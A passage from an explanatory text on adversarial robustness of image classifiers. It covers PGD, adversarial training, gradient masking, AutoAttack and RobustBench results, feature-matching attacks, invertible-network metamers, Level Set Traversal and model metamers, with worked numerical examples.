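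Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a version with a random start, and it became the standard attack under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). For an L-infinity budget, it works as follows:

1. Random start: add a random amount between −ε and ε to each pixel value.
2. Step: compute the gradient at the current image and move each value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
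3. Projection: if a value is now more than ε from the original, move it back to the limit.
4. Clipping: if a value is outside the range from 0 to 1, move it back to the nearer end.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

An attacker can also run the whole procedure from several random starts and keep the best result. With an L2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than the budget. For example, a perturbation of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so with a budget of 0.25, the projection halves it to (0.15, 0.2).

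Here are two steps of PGD on the two-pixel image, with α = 0.06 and a random start of (+0.02, −0.03):

| Stage | Pixels before projection | Pixels after projection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | | (0.50, 0.20) | 0.150 |
| Random start | | (0.52, 0.17) | 0.128 |
| First step | (0.58, 0.23) | (0.58, 0.23) | 0.008 |
| Second step | (0.64, 0.17) | (0.60, 0.17) | −0.080 |

At the random start, the gradient of the score is (−2.6, −0.6), so the first step brightens both pixels. The gradient then becomes (−1.4, 0.6), so the second step brightens the first pixel further but darkens the second. This would put the first pixel at 0.64, but the projection returns it to 0.60. The score is now negative and the label is wrong. Clipping has no effect here, but if the first pixel had started at 0.95, clipping would have stopped it at 1 instead of 1.05.

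PGD could get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended far apart, with perturbations at nearly right angles to each other, but their final losses were almost the same. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on the gradient of the loss would do much better than PGD. Later tests supported this for the team's own networks but not for many others.

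### Training against the strongest attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training problem. Mądry and colleagues wrote the objective as

minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over allowed δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its label and δ for the perturbation. The inner maximization is the attack and the outer minimization is the training. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no allowed perturbation can fool the network on it, whichever attack produces the perturbation.

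Each training round uses PGD to alter the images, then updates the weights on the altered images. Danskin's theorem, from optimization theory, justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Networks with ReLU are not smooth, and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments. The method is slow because, with seven attack steps per image, each update needs about eight gradient computations instead of one.

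The usual L-infinity budgets are 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 (about 0.031) for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 (about 0.016) for ImageNet. The table shows how Mądry and colleagues' trained networks did against increasingly strong attacks:

| Attack | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One sign step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD as used in training (40 steps on MNIST, 7 on CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
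| Longer PGD (100 steps and 20 restarts on MNIST, 20 steps on CIFAR-10) | 89.3% | 45.8% |

With ordinary training, one sign step cut the same MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. But the protection from adversarial training ends close to the perturbation limit used in training, and on MNIST accuracy dropped sharply just above 0.3.

Training on one-step examples did not work at these budgets. The sign method produces such a narrow set of images that the networks learned to recognize those specific images, and PGD still fooled them. One-step training is reasonable only when the budget is small enough for the loss to be nearly linear within it. Network size also mattered, because a network needs a more complicated boundary to keep whole regions around the images on the correct side. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task assigned every image to the same class when trained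 with PGD.

### Gradient masking

A gradient-based attack can fail because no adversarial example exists or because the gradient doesn't lead to one. In the second case, the defence masks the gradient, and the model remains just as vulnerable to an attacker who finds another way to search. Carlini and Wagner showed this for defensive distillation.

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the image to an ordinary classifier. A pixel at 0.52 becomes 0.5, and so does one at 0.521, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot move. But raising the pixel to 0.56 still changes what the classifier receives. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) solves this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the model normally to get its output but leaves out the rounding when computing the gradient. The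 resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but rounding changes the image so little that the gradient can still guide the attack over many steps.

They describe two other ways a defence can spoil the gradient. Some defences transform the image at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next, but the attacker can average the gradient over many draws. Other defences run a long optimization loop on the image before classifying it, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes as it passes back through the loop. Here the attacker can rewrite the problem in terms of variables that avoid the loop.

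Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR conference in 2018, whose developers claimed they could resist attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on making the model's gradients less useful to attackers. Athalye and colleagues' attacks broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to 9% or less, and partly broke the seventh. The other two defences used adversarial training, and Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

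Five signs suggest that a defence masks its gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative attack is stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images. With no limit, the attacker could replace the picture entirely, so a working attack should always succeed.
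- Random sampling within the budget, for example of 100,000 points, finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack succeed more often.

Athalye and colleagues caution that these signs may not reveal every case, so passing all five checks does not prove that a defence works.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

By 2020, many researchers were testing their own defences with PGD and choosing its settings themselves, so a poor choice could make a defence look stronger than it was. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to replace this practice. It runs four attacks with the same settings for every model, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. For example, if one attack fools a model on images 1 to 40 out of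 100 and another on images 31 to 70, accuracy is 60% under either attack alone but 30% when both are counted.

**APGD with cross-entropy.** The first attack fixes PGD's step size problem. Large steps explore the allowed region but overshoot, while small steps can settle on a poor maximum. Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with steps of 2ε and, in a run of 100 steps, checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it returns to the best image so far. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous move, which smooths the path.

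**APGD with a loss that ignores scale.** The second attack keeps the same search but replaces cross-entropy, whose gradient can round to zero when the logits are large. The new loss, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is

−(Z_y − the highest other logit) / (the highest logit − the third-highest logit),

where Z_y is the correct class's logit. With logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse, and a picture of a cat, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so a defence cannot hide behind large logits. The Carlini-Wagner loss uses only the top of this fraction, so its size still depends on the scale.

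AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the loss and targets each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits in turn. One CIFAR-10 model kept 48.4% accuracy under the untargeted form and 35.9% under the targeted form. Any wrong label counts as a success for the untargeted form, so its search must have been getting stuck before it reached adversarial examples that the targeted form found.

The fast adaptive boundary (FAB) attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of the highest loss within the budget. Like DeepFool, it uses a linear approximation of the boundary between two classes. Croce and Hein included it in AutoAttack because it searches differently from APGD and works on some models with masked gradients. It targets nine chosen classes, because handling all 1,000 ImageNet classes at every step would take too much time and memory.

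**Square Attack**, the last of the four, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and uses the model's scores to decide which to keep, for up to 5,000 queries. Gradient masking doesn't affect it, so it serves as a check on the other three attacks. It was also the strongest of the four on all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested, though on one it tied with another attack.

Each attack except the second failed badly on at least one defence. The table gives the accuracy that each left on four CIFAR-10 models, at a budget of 8/255 or very close to it:

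| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Neural level sets | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Jacobian regularization | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

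The level-set model has such large logits that almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD work far better. On the k-winners-take-all model, the gradient-free attack worked best, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list.

Croce and Hein tested 49 models without random components, and AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's result was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from a test with 180 restarts. Changing the loss strengthened the attack more than changing the step size did. Across 43 models, switching from the best fixed-step PGD to APGD lowered average robust accuracy from 54.8% to 54.0% with cross-entropy,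 and switching to the new loss lowered it to 48.5%.

For randomized defences, AutoAttack has a variant that averages each gradient over 20 runs of the model. Croce and Hein ran nine such tests on six randomized models, and every test gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. They describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and say researchers should also use attacks designed for the specific defence.

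### Current scores on CIFAR-10

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. It excludes models that use randomness or run an optimization loop on the image, since these often mask gradients. Its maintainers also invite better attacks and tests designed for one defence. If one of these lowers a model's score, the leaderboard shows the lower score as the best known robust accuracy.

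In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 model with the best known robust accuracy on RobustBench was one from 2024. It labelled 93.68% of ordinary test images correctly, and 73.71% under attack. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained has 44.04% robust accuracy, and a network with ordinary training has 0%, despite 94.78% accuracy on ordinary images. Much of the progress since 2017 has come from larger networks and more data. The leading model used 300 million synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 has 60,000 real ones.

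MeanSparse adds a component to the leading model to suppress small variations in the features. Under AutoAttack alone, it scores higher than the leading model, with a robust accuracy of 75.28%. When testers used BPDA to get around the added component, robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the leading model's. Another entry, based on a neural differential equation, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers also tried images made against the model it was built from. AutoAttack can therefore still overestimate robustness by several points, even on models that meet the leaderboard's rules.

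In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) reported a higher accuracy under attack in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 76.63% on CIFAR-10, for a network of coupled oscillators that had never trained on adversarial examples. The network starts from random states, so they used the randomized version of AutoAttack, and the result is not directly comparable with the leaderboard. The figure also overestimates robustness, because images made against an ordinary ResNet-50, without access to the oscillator network, reduced its accuracy to 70.59%, lower than the white-box test did. On current evidence, the 2024 model therefore still leads, and Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower their figure further.

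### ImageNet, and the cost in ordinary accuracy

On ImageNet, the only L-infinity model that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 had a robust accuracy of 27.6% at a budget of 4/255. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list much higher values for four recent models at the same budget. All four trained on three-step PGD examples:

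| Model | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

The last two models are among the stronger entries on RobustBench, whose 30 ImageNet models average 46.7%. The values in the table come from 1,000 images, so each has a margin of error of about three points. PGD comes within five points of AutoAttack on all four models, as expected if adversarial training had not masked their gradients.

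Robust models make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured this cost for 186 models from RobustBench by comparing their clean accuracy with that of models without adversarial training. CIFAR-100 is a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The gaps are averages in percentage points:

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Gap to the best standard model | Gap to a standard model of the same or similar design |
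|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The gap to the best standard model overstates how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because some of the best standard models have newer designs or used enormous amounts of extra data. The last column is a fairer measure, though Bunzel had to match about half of the models with a related design. When he kept only exact matches, the CIFAR-100 gap shrank to 14.0 points. The ImageNet gap of 8.5 points is the most reliable of these estimates because all its matches were exact. The newest models do better than the averages, and the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 are 5.9 points behind the best standard model.

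### Can AI agents do the testing?

An expert studying a defence could find some weaknesses that fixed attacks miss, but this takes time. In 2025, Nicholas Carlini and others measured whether AI agents could do this work instead. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that the best agent broke 75% of the defences in stylized exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. A stronger language model broke 54% and 21%, respectively. Agents have improved quickly since then, so these rates probably understate what current ones can do. The gap between exercises and real code matters more for evaluation, because new defences arrive as real code.

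Talluri also built a tool that screens a model for masked gradients before running attacks that need a lot of computation. Of the configurations it flagged on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models, 92% did mask their gradients. This figure doesn't measure how many cases the tool missed.

### What a robust accuracy measures

Attacks give only an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy. For a few models, a mathematical proof also gives a lower limit. One CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and a proven minimum of 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy is between the two. However, its accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.73%, and the leading models have no such proof.

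The score applies to one norm and one budget. When Talluri tested leading models with several kinds of change, their worst result was 23.5 points below their average. A high score also doesn't mean that a model classifies images as people do. Reznik and colleagues designed images to make each model's answer differ from another's, and on these images the four ImageNet models matched people's answers only about half the time, no better than chance.

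AutoAttack counts every changed label within the budget as an error, even if the new label is right. It does not search for images whose content has changed while the model's label has stayed the same, so these failures do not lower the model's score.

The classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, with a threshold of 0.5, is an extreme case. If the digits contain only pure black and pure white pixels, changing a pixel by up to 0.3 can't move it across the threshold, so the classifier's robust accuracy at that budget equals its clean accuracy. But if grey strokes of brightness 0.3 make people read a 1 as a 4, the classifier still outputs "1", and AutoAttack counts that output as correct.

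## Feature-matching attacks: same features, different picture

AutoAttack evaluates a model only by its final label. A feature-matching attack targets the model's intermediate layers. It slightly changes one picture, the source, so that its features in those layers come close to those of another picture, the guide. The model then usually gives both pictures the same label, although the changed picture still looks like the source to people.

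### One photograph with the features of another

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, introduced this attack. If φ(I) is the list of activations that an image I produces at the chosen layer, the attacker looks for the image that solves this problem:

- minimize ‖φ(I) − φ(guide)‖₂², the squared distance between the two lists of features,
- subject to ‖I − source‖∞ < δ, so that no pixel value moves by δ or more.

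The optimization problem doesn't use labels. In most experiments δ was 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1. The optimizer was L-BFGS with limits on each pixel, the same kind Szegedy and colleagues had used. The main network was Caffenet, a close relative of AlexNet, and the main layer was FC7, the last one before the logits. By FC7, the network has reduced an image of 154,587 values to 4,096 features.

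For 95 of 100 random pairs of ImageNet pictures, Caffenet gave the altered image the guide's label, and it never gave the source's label. Five other networks, including two trained to recognize scenes such as kitchens and beaches, gave the altered image the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases. The guide never became visible in the altered picture, even when larger values of δ made the changes noticeable.

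The altered images' features moved close to the guide's. At δ = 10, the distance between the altered image and the guide at FC7 was on average 12% of the distance between the source and the guide. Only 8% of the altered images were closer to their source than two images of the source's class typically are to each other. When Sabour and colleagues reconstructed pictures from the activations at several layers, those from early layers resembled the source and those from later layers resembled the guide.

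The match is specific to one network. Other networks mislabelled 54% of the altered images on average, but they usually didn't choose the guide's label.

### How this differs from an attack on the label

An ordinary targeted attack also produces a picture of a car that the network labels "dog". Sabour and colleagues compared the two kinds of picture by looking at where their features lie among those of real photographs.

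On Caffenet, the three training images with features closest to the guide's were also the three closest to the altered image's for 71% of pairs, and the two sets shared at least two images for 95%. On GoogLeNet, the figures were 87% and 100%. In statistical tests of the surrounding region, the altered image also looked like an ordinary member of the guide's neighbourhood at FC7. Images made with the method of Szegedy and colleagues were misclassified but did not look like ordinary members of their neighbourhood, because a model fitted around their nearest real neighbour described their features poorly.

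A second test compared which units were active, meaning that ReLU had not set them to zero. If the source activates units 1 to 4 and the altered image activates units 3 to 6, they have two active units in common out of six, an overlap of 33%. The average overlaps with the source on Caffenet were:

| Layer | Feature-matching attack | Attack on the label |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 78% | 94% |
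| Third convolutional layer | 60% | 85% |
| Fifth convolutional layer | 33% | 70% |
| FC7 | 12% | 39% |

Both attacks barely changed the number of active units in the convolutional layers. The feature-matching attack therefore switched many units off and about as many others on, while the label attack left most of the source's pattern of active units in place.

Some of this contrast may come from the size of the changes. The attack of Szegedy and colleagues searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong label, so it stops soon after crossing the decision boundary. The feature-matching attack continues until it uses up its budget or stops making progress. An attack on the label with the same budget might also move further into the new class.

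### Tests of two explanations

If the linearity argument also explained feature matching, an attacker should be able to replace the network with its linear approximation at the source image and still find a good match. Sabour and colleagues tried this at layer FC7. The distance to the guide never fell below 80% of its original value, whereas the full attack had reduced it to 12%.

The linear approximation therefore fails over the distance that feature matching needs. It may still be good enough to change a label, which is much easier because one logit only has to overtake another. A match at FC7 requires 4,096 numbers to approach chosen values at the same time.

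The other explanation was that the weakness comes from training. To test it, they attacked copies of Caffenet with random weights. The table gives the distance that remained between the altered image and the guide, as a fraction of the distance between the source and the guide:

| Layer and weights | δ = 5 | δ = 10 | δ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC7, trained | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| FC7, random and orthonormal | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
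| FC7, ordinary random | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Second convolutional layer, trained | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Second convolutional layer, random and orthonormal | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Second convolutional layer, ordinary random | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

In the orthonormal version, the random weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other. At FC7, this untrained network was as easy to attack as the trained one, so its structure must account for much of the effect. This agrees with Daniely and Mehalel's proof that untrained convolutional networks are vulnerable to small perturbations that change the output. Neither result rules out that some other kind of training could remove the weakness.

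Layers with fewer features were not always easier to match, even though the attack has fewer numbers to control. FC7, the smallest layer tested, was the easiest to match, but the attack got closer to the guide at the third convolutional layer, with 64,896 features, than at an earlier layer with 43,264.

The attack often needed such a large δ on handwritten digits and other low-resolution pictures that traces of the guide became visible. It also often failed at FC7 on a version of Caffenet further trained to recognize photographic styles, although it still worked on that network when it matched the class scores instead of the FC7 features.

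### Recombining two images exactly

Optimization only brings the features close together, but Jacobsen and colleagues built a network for which the match is exact. An ordinary network discards information, so nobody can recover a picture from its logits. Their network, a fully invertible RevNet, outputs as many numbers as it receives, and running its layers backwards recovers the original picture. One output number per class serves as a logit, and the classifier ignores the rest. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, that would mean 10 logits and 774 unused values.

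The attack, which they call metameric sampling, has three steps:

1. Run picture A through the network and keep its logits.
2. Run picture B through the network and keep its unused values.
3. Join the two lists and run the network backwards to get a new picture.

Suppose a network takes two pixels as input. Its logit is their sum, and its unused value is the first pixel minus the second. Picture A is (0.9, 0.1), with a sum of 1.0 and a difference of 0.8. Picture B is (0.2, 0.6), with a sum of 0.8 and a difference of −0.4. The new picture must have A's sum, 1.0, and B's difference, −0.4, and the only picture with both is (0.3, 0.7). It looks much like B, with the left pixel darker than the right, but it has the same logit as A.

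The same thing happened on MNIST and ImageNet. The unused values determined almost everything that people could see, so the new picture looked like B, sometimes with coloured blotches. On ImageNet, all 1,000 logits were identical to A's, and so were the probabilities. The network classified ImageNet about as accurately as two standard networks, with an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for VGG19 and 30.4% for ResNet-18.

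The unused values also contained a lot of information about the class. When Jacobsen and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the unused values of the MNIST network, it mislabelled 0.34% of test digits, compared with 0.39% for the logits. They attribute the network's failure to use this information to the cross-entropy loss, which does not train a network to use more evidence once the evidence it already uses predicts the label. They propose a different loss.

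Invertible networks are unusual, so they repeated the attack on ResNet-152, a standard ImageNet network, which again required optimization. Starting from one photograph, they took 3,000 gradient steps to reduce the mean squared difference between its 1,000 logits and those of another photograph. This is the attack of Sabour and colleagues, applied to the logits and with no limit on the size of the change. Their example pictures show the same failure as in the invertible network.

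### The same picture from two starting points

Without a budget, either kind of attack can produce the same altered picture, and feature matching is a clear case. Jacobsen and colleagues express this as two sets of conditions that the altered picture x′ satisfies at once, with f for the classifier and O for the oracle:

- x′ = x₁ + Δ₁, with f(x′) ≠ f(x₁) and O(x′) = O(x₁)
- x′ = x₂ + Δ₂, with f(x′) = f(x₂) and O(x′) ≠ O(x₂)

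One example by Sabour and colleagues starts with a photograph of a car, x₁, and uses a photograph of a dog called Max, x₂, as the guide. The resulting image, x′, differs from the car photograph by less than 10 brightness levels per pixel value. This change, Δ₁, alters the network's answer, but a person still sees a car. The same x′ can also be described as the photograph of Max plus a change, Δ₂, that replaces the whole dog with a car, which alters a person's answer but not the network's.

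Without a limit on the size of the change, then, the two attacks involve the same picture and the same mistake. People see a car and the network labels it a dog. A network that labelled x′ correctly would defeat both attacks. They differ only in what the experimenter measures. The experimenter can measure the distance from x₁ to see how small a change can alter the output, or the distance from x₂ to see how large a change can preserve it.

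A size limit restores the distinction because the recombined picture is usually much closer to one of the two original pictures than to the other. In the two-pixel example, suppose that people go by which pixel is brighter and answer "left" for A and "right" for B. The model outputs "left" if the sum of the pixels is above 0.9 and "right" otherwise, so it is correct on both. For the recombined picture (0.3, 0.7), people answer "right" and the model outputs "left". This picture differs from B by 0.1 per pixel and from A by 0.6. With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the attack can only start from B, so it is output-changing.

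A picture can fit both descriptions within one budget only if it lies within ε of both x₁ and x₂, which requires x₁ and x₂ to be at most 2ε apart. With a budget of 10 levels, every pixel value in the photograph of the car would have to be within 20 levels of the matching value in the photograph of the dog. Unrelated photographs do not agree that closely. Simple drawings such as digits can, and with a larger budget the two descriptions can overlap.

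### Along the gradient or at right angles to it

The two kinds of change also point in different directions in the two-pixel example. The model's score is the sum of the pixels, so its input gradient is (1, 1). The step from B to the recombined picture is (0.1, 0.1), which points along the gradient. The step from A is (−0.6, 0.6), which is perpendicular to it.

If g is the gradient of some output, a small change v moves that output by about g·v, the sum of the products of their entries. An output-changing attack makes this sum large by following the gradient or its signs. A change at right angles to g has g·v = 0, so it leaves the output roughly unchanged. For the step from A, the sum is 1 × (−0.6) + 1 × 0.6 = 0.

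*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) extends this to curved functions. Any smooth path that keeps the output constant is at right angles to the gradient at every point, because the output's rate of change along the path is zero. The gradient changes direction as the picture changes, so an attacker who wants to change the picture a lot has to recompute the gradient along the way.

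A photograph with 150,528 values has one direction along the gradient of a given output and 150,527 independent directions at right angles to it. An attacker who wants to keep all 1,000 logits must avoid at most 1,000 directions, which leaves at least 149,528. Keeping all 4,096 features of a layer still leaves at least 146,432. Some of these directions change what people see, so an attacker can make large changes to the picture while preserving the output.

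If a model returns as many numbers as it receives and loses no information, no change to the input can leave all of its outputs the same. Balasubramanian and colleagues compare the two searches for a linear model of this kind. Suppose the model multiplies the first pixel by 10 and the second by 0.1. Changing the first pixel by 0.1 moves the output by 1, while the same change to the second moves it by 0.01. An output-changing attack would use the first pixel, and an attack meant to disturb the output as little as possible would use the second. In general, the two directions are again at right angles and correspond to the largest and smallest singular values of the model's matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches a change in each direction.

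### Level Set Traversal

A level set is the set of all pictures for which a model has the same confidence in a given class. Balasubramanian and colleagues wrote an algorithm, Level Set Traversal, that starts at a source picture and walks towards a target picture from another class while trying to stay at the same level of confidence. Each round has five steps:

1. Subtract the current picture from the target to get the difference that remains.
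2. Compute the gradient g of the loss for the source's label.
3. Remove the part of the difference that lies along g, and move by 1% of what is left.
4. Change each pixel value by at most 0.002 in the direction that lowers the loss, to make up for any confidence lost because the level set curves.
5. Stop if the confidence has fallen more than 0.2 below its value for the source. Otherwise, begin again, for up to 400 rounds.

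In a two-pixel example with g = (1, 0) and a remaining difference of (3, 4), the part along the gradient is (3, 0), so the allowed move is (0, 4). 1% of that move is (0, 0.04), which changes only the second pixel. If the gradient never changed, the walk would never get closer to the target than a distance of 3.

In a large photograph with 150,528 values, blocking one direction hardly matters. If the difference between two pictures is unrelated to the gradient g, only about 1/388 of its length lies along g. Almost none of the movement is blocked, so 400 rounds that each close 1% of the remaining distance leave about 1.8% of the original distance, since 0.99 to the power of 400 is 0.018.

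On ImageNet, they tested about 1,000 source pictures with five targets each. These are the results for networks with ordinary training, where DeiT-S is a vision transformer and pixel values run from 0 to 1:

| | ResNet-50, ImageNet | DeiT-S, ImageNet | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square difference from the target | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| Largest difference in any pixel value | 0.046 | 0.116 | 0.071 |
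| Confidence in the source's class, original picture | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Average confidence on the straight line from the source to the final picture | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Average confidence inside a triangle of the source and two final pictures | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

In one case, ResNet-50 kept labelling a picture "goose" with very high confidence as it changed from a goose into a Scottish terrier. The final picture was almost indistinguishable from the target photograph. For ResNet-50, the largest difference from the target averaged 0.046, or about 12 brightness levels, which is close to the limit Sabour and colleagues used. So here too, the final picture is a small output-changing perturbation when compared with the terrier photograph instead of the goose.

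On the straight lines from the source pictures to those produced by Level Set Traversal, ResNet-50's confidence in the shared label stayed high throughout. The same was not true of an ordinary targeted attack. Balasubramanian and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of pictures and used such an attack to give one picture in each pair the label of the other. They then followed the straight line between the altered picture and the real one whose label it had received. ResNet-50 was confident in the shared label at both ends, but its confidence dropped to almost zero in between.

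The paper calls the ordinary attack's pictures disconnected from the target, but a curved path might keep the confidence high where a straight line does not. The evidence is stronger that straight, high-confidence lines run from a photograph of a goose to near-copies of pictures from many other classes. The paper compares this high-confidence region to a star. The triangles support that shape for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, because confidence is much lower between two arms than along them.

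It is less clear why the lines should be straight, since the algorithm follows a bent path. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that it has to do with ReLU units, which make a network linear within each of a huge number of small regions, so its score has one fixed gradient in each. A line that crosses 100 regions has to be at right angles to at most 100 gradients to keep the score constant, which typically leaves more than 150,000 directions. This makes such lines plausible but does not prove that one leads to almost any target.

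The method preserves less than a feature-matching attack does, because it holds only the confidence in the source's class steady, while the features and the other probabilities may change. It also needs a useful gradient, so masked gradients would interfere with it as they do with PGD. The algorithm is too slow to use in every round of training because it runs for several hundred steps, and with only 10 the result still looks clearly different from the target.

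### Model metamers

The attacks described so far begin with a photograph. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) began with random noise and changed it until the activations it produced at a chosen layer matched those of a photograph. They put no limit on the change. The word "metamer" comes from research on human vision, where metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look the same, as two mixtures of coloured light can.

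If a network ignored only what people ignore, a metamer of a photograph of a dog should still look like a dog to people. The experimenters tested this by asking people to sort metamers into 16 categories. The experimenters used a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than the activations for random pairs of images match each other.

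People easily recognized metamers from the early layers. Their accuracy fell with depth in all ten image networks and was close to chance for the last layers, although the networks recognized these metamers as accurately as the original photographs. Many of the metamers looked like noise. Four networks trained without labels gave similar results, so the invariance doesn't come from training on class labels alone. Training on pictures with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, didn't make the metamers easier to recognize.

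A metamer that looks like noise belongs to the garbage class, so it isn't an invariance-based attack under Tramèr and colleagues' definition. It resembles the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues, except that it reproduces a whole layer of activations instead of just producing one high-confidence label.

The starting point of the search strongly affects the result. Many pictures, including the original photograph, share the same activations at a late layer, and a search that starts from noise tends to end at a noisy picture. When Feather and colleagues added a preference for smooth images to the search, metamers of AlexNet became more recognizable, but they were still much less recognizable than photographs. The experiment therefore shows that unrecognizable matches exist and are easy to find, but not what share of all matches they make up.

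Some of what a network ignores is specific to that network. Feather and colleagues found that other networks also failed to recognize the metamers that people failed to recognize. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make better metamers by matching several networks at once, taking ten steps on one network, then ten on the next, and so on for 40,000 steps. Even metamers from late layers showed recognizable objects when the group was four convolutional networks, but not when it was four ordinary vision transformers. The study mainly measured recognition by other networks, so it provides less evidence about people than the 2023 experiment does.

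Lukas and colleagues also compared metamers directly with output-changing attacks by repeating the search with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Other networks frequently mislabelled the resulting images, which the researchers liken to ordinary adversarial examples. The comparison is weak because, according to the listed settings, the search starts from an almost uniform grey image, and changing that image by at most 8/255 leaves little for any network to recognize.

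*Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (Ono, Yamashita and colleagues, 2026) extends metamers to models that predict brain activity. The researchers combined 80 image networks with brain-scan data, so that each model predicted how a visual area would respond to a picture. They sorted the models into 15 families by network design and made 9,000 metamers, each of which kept one family's predictions nearly unchanged. Predictions moved by an average of 0.087 for the family that the metamer was made for and 0.413 for the others, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated photographs. Models with different designs therefore ignore some of the same changes, but far from all of them.

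### Both searches with one algorithm

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, describe a method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, that can search for either kind of image. It starts from a reference picture and watches one unit in the network, such as the output for "cup". The search has two goals at once, and the experimenter reverses both to switch from one kind of image to the other:

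- Invariant images: make the picture as different as possible from the reference, and keep the unit's activation as close as possible to its original value.
- Adversarial images: keep the picture as close as possible to the reference, and change the unit's activation as much as possible.

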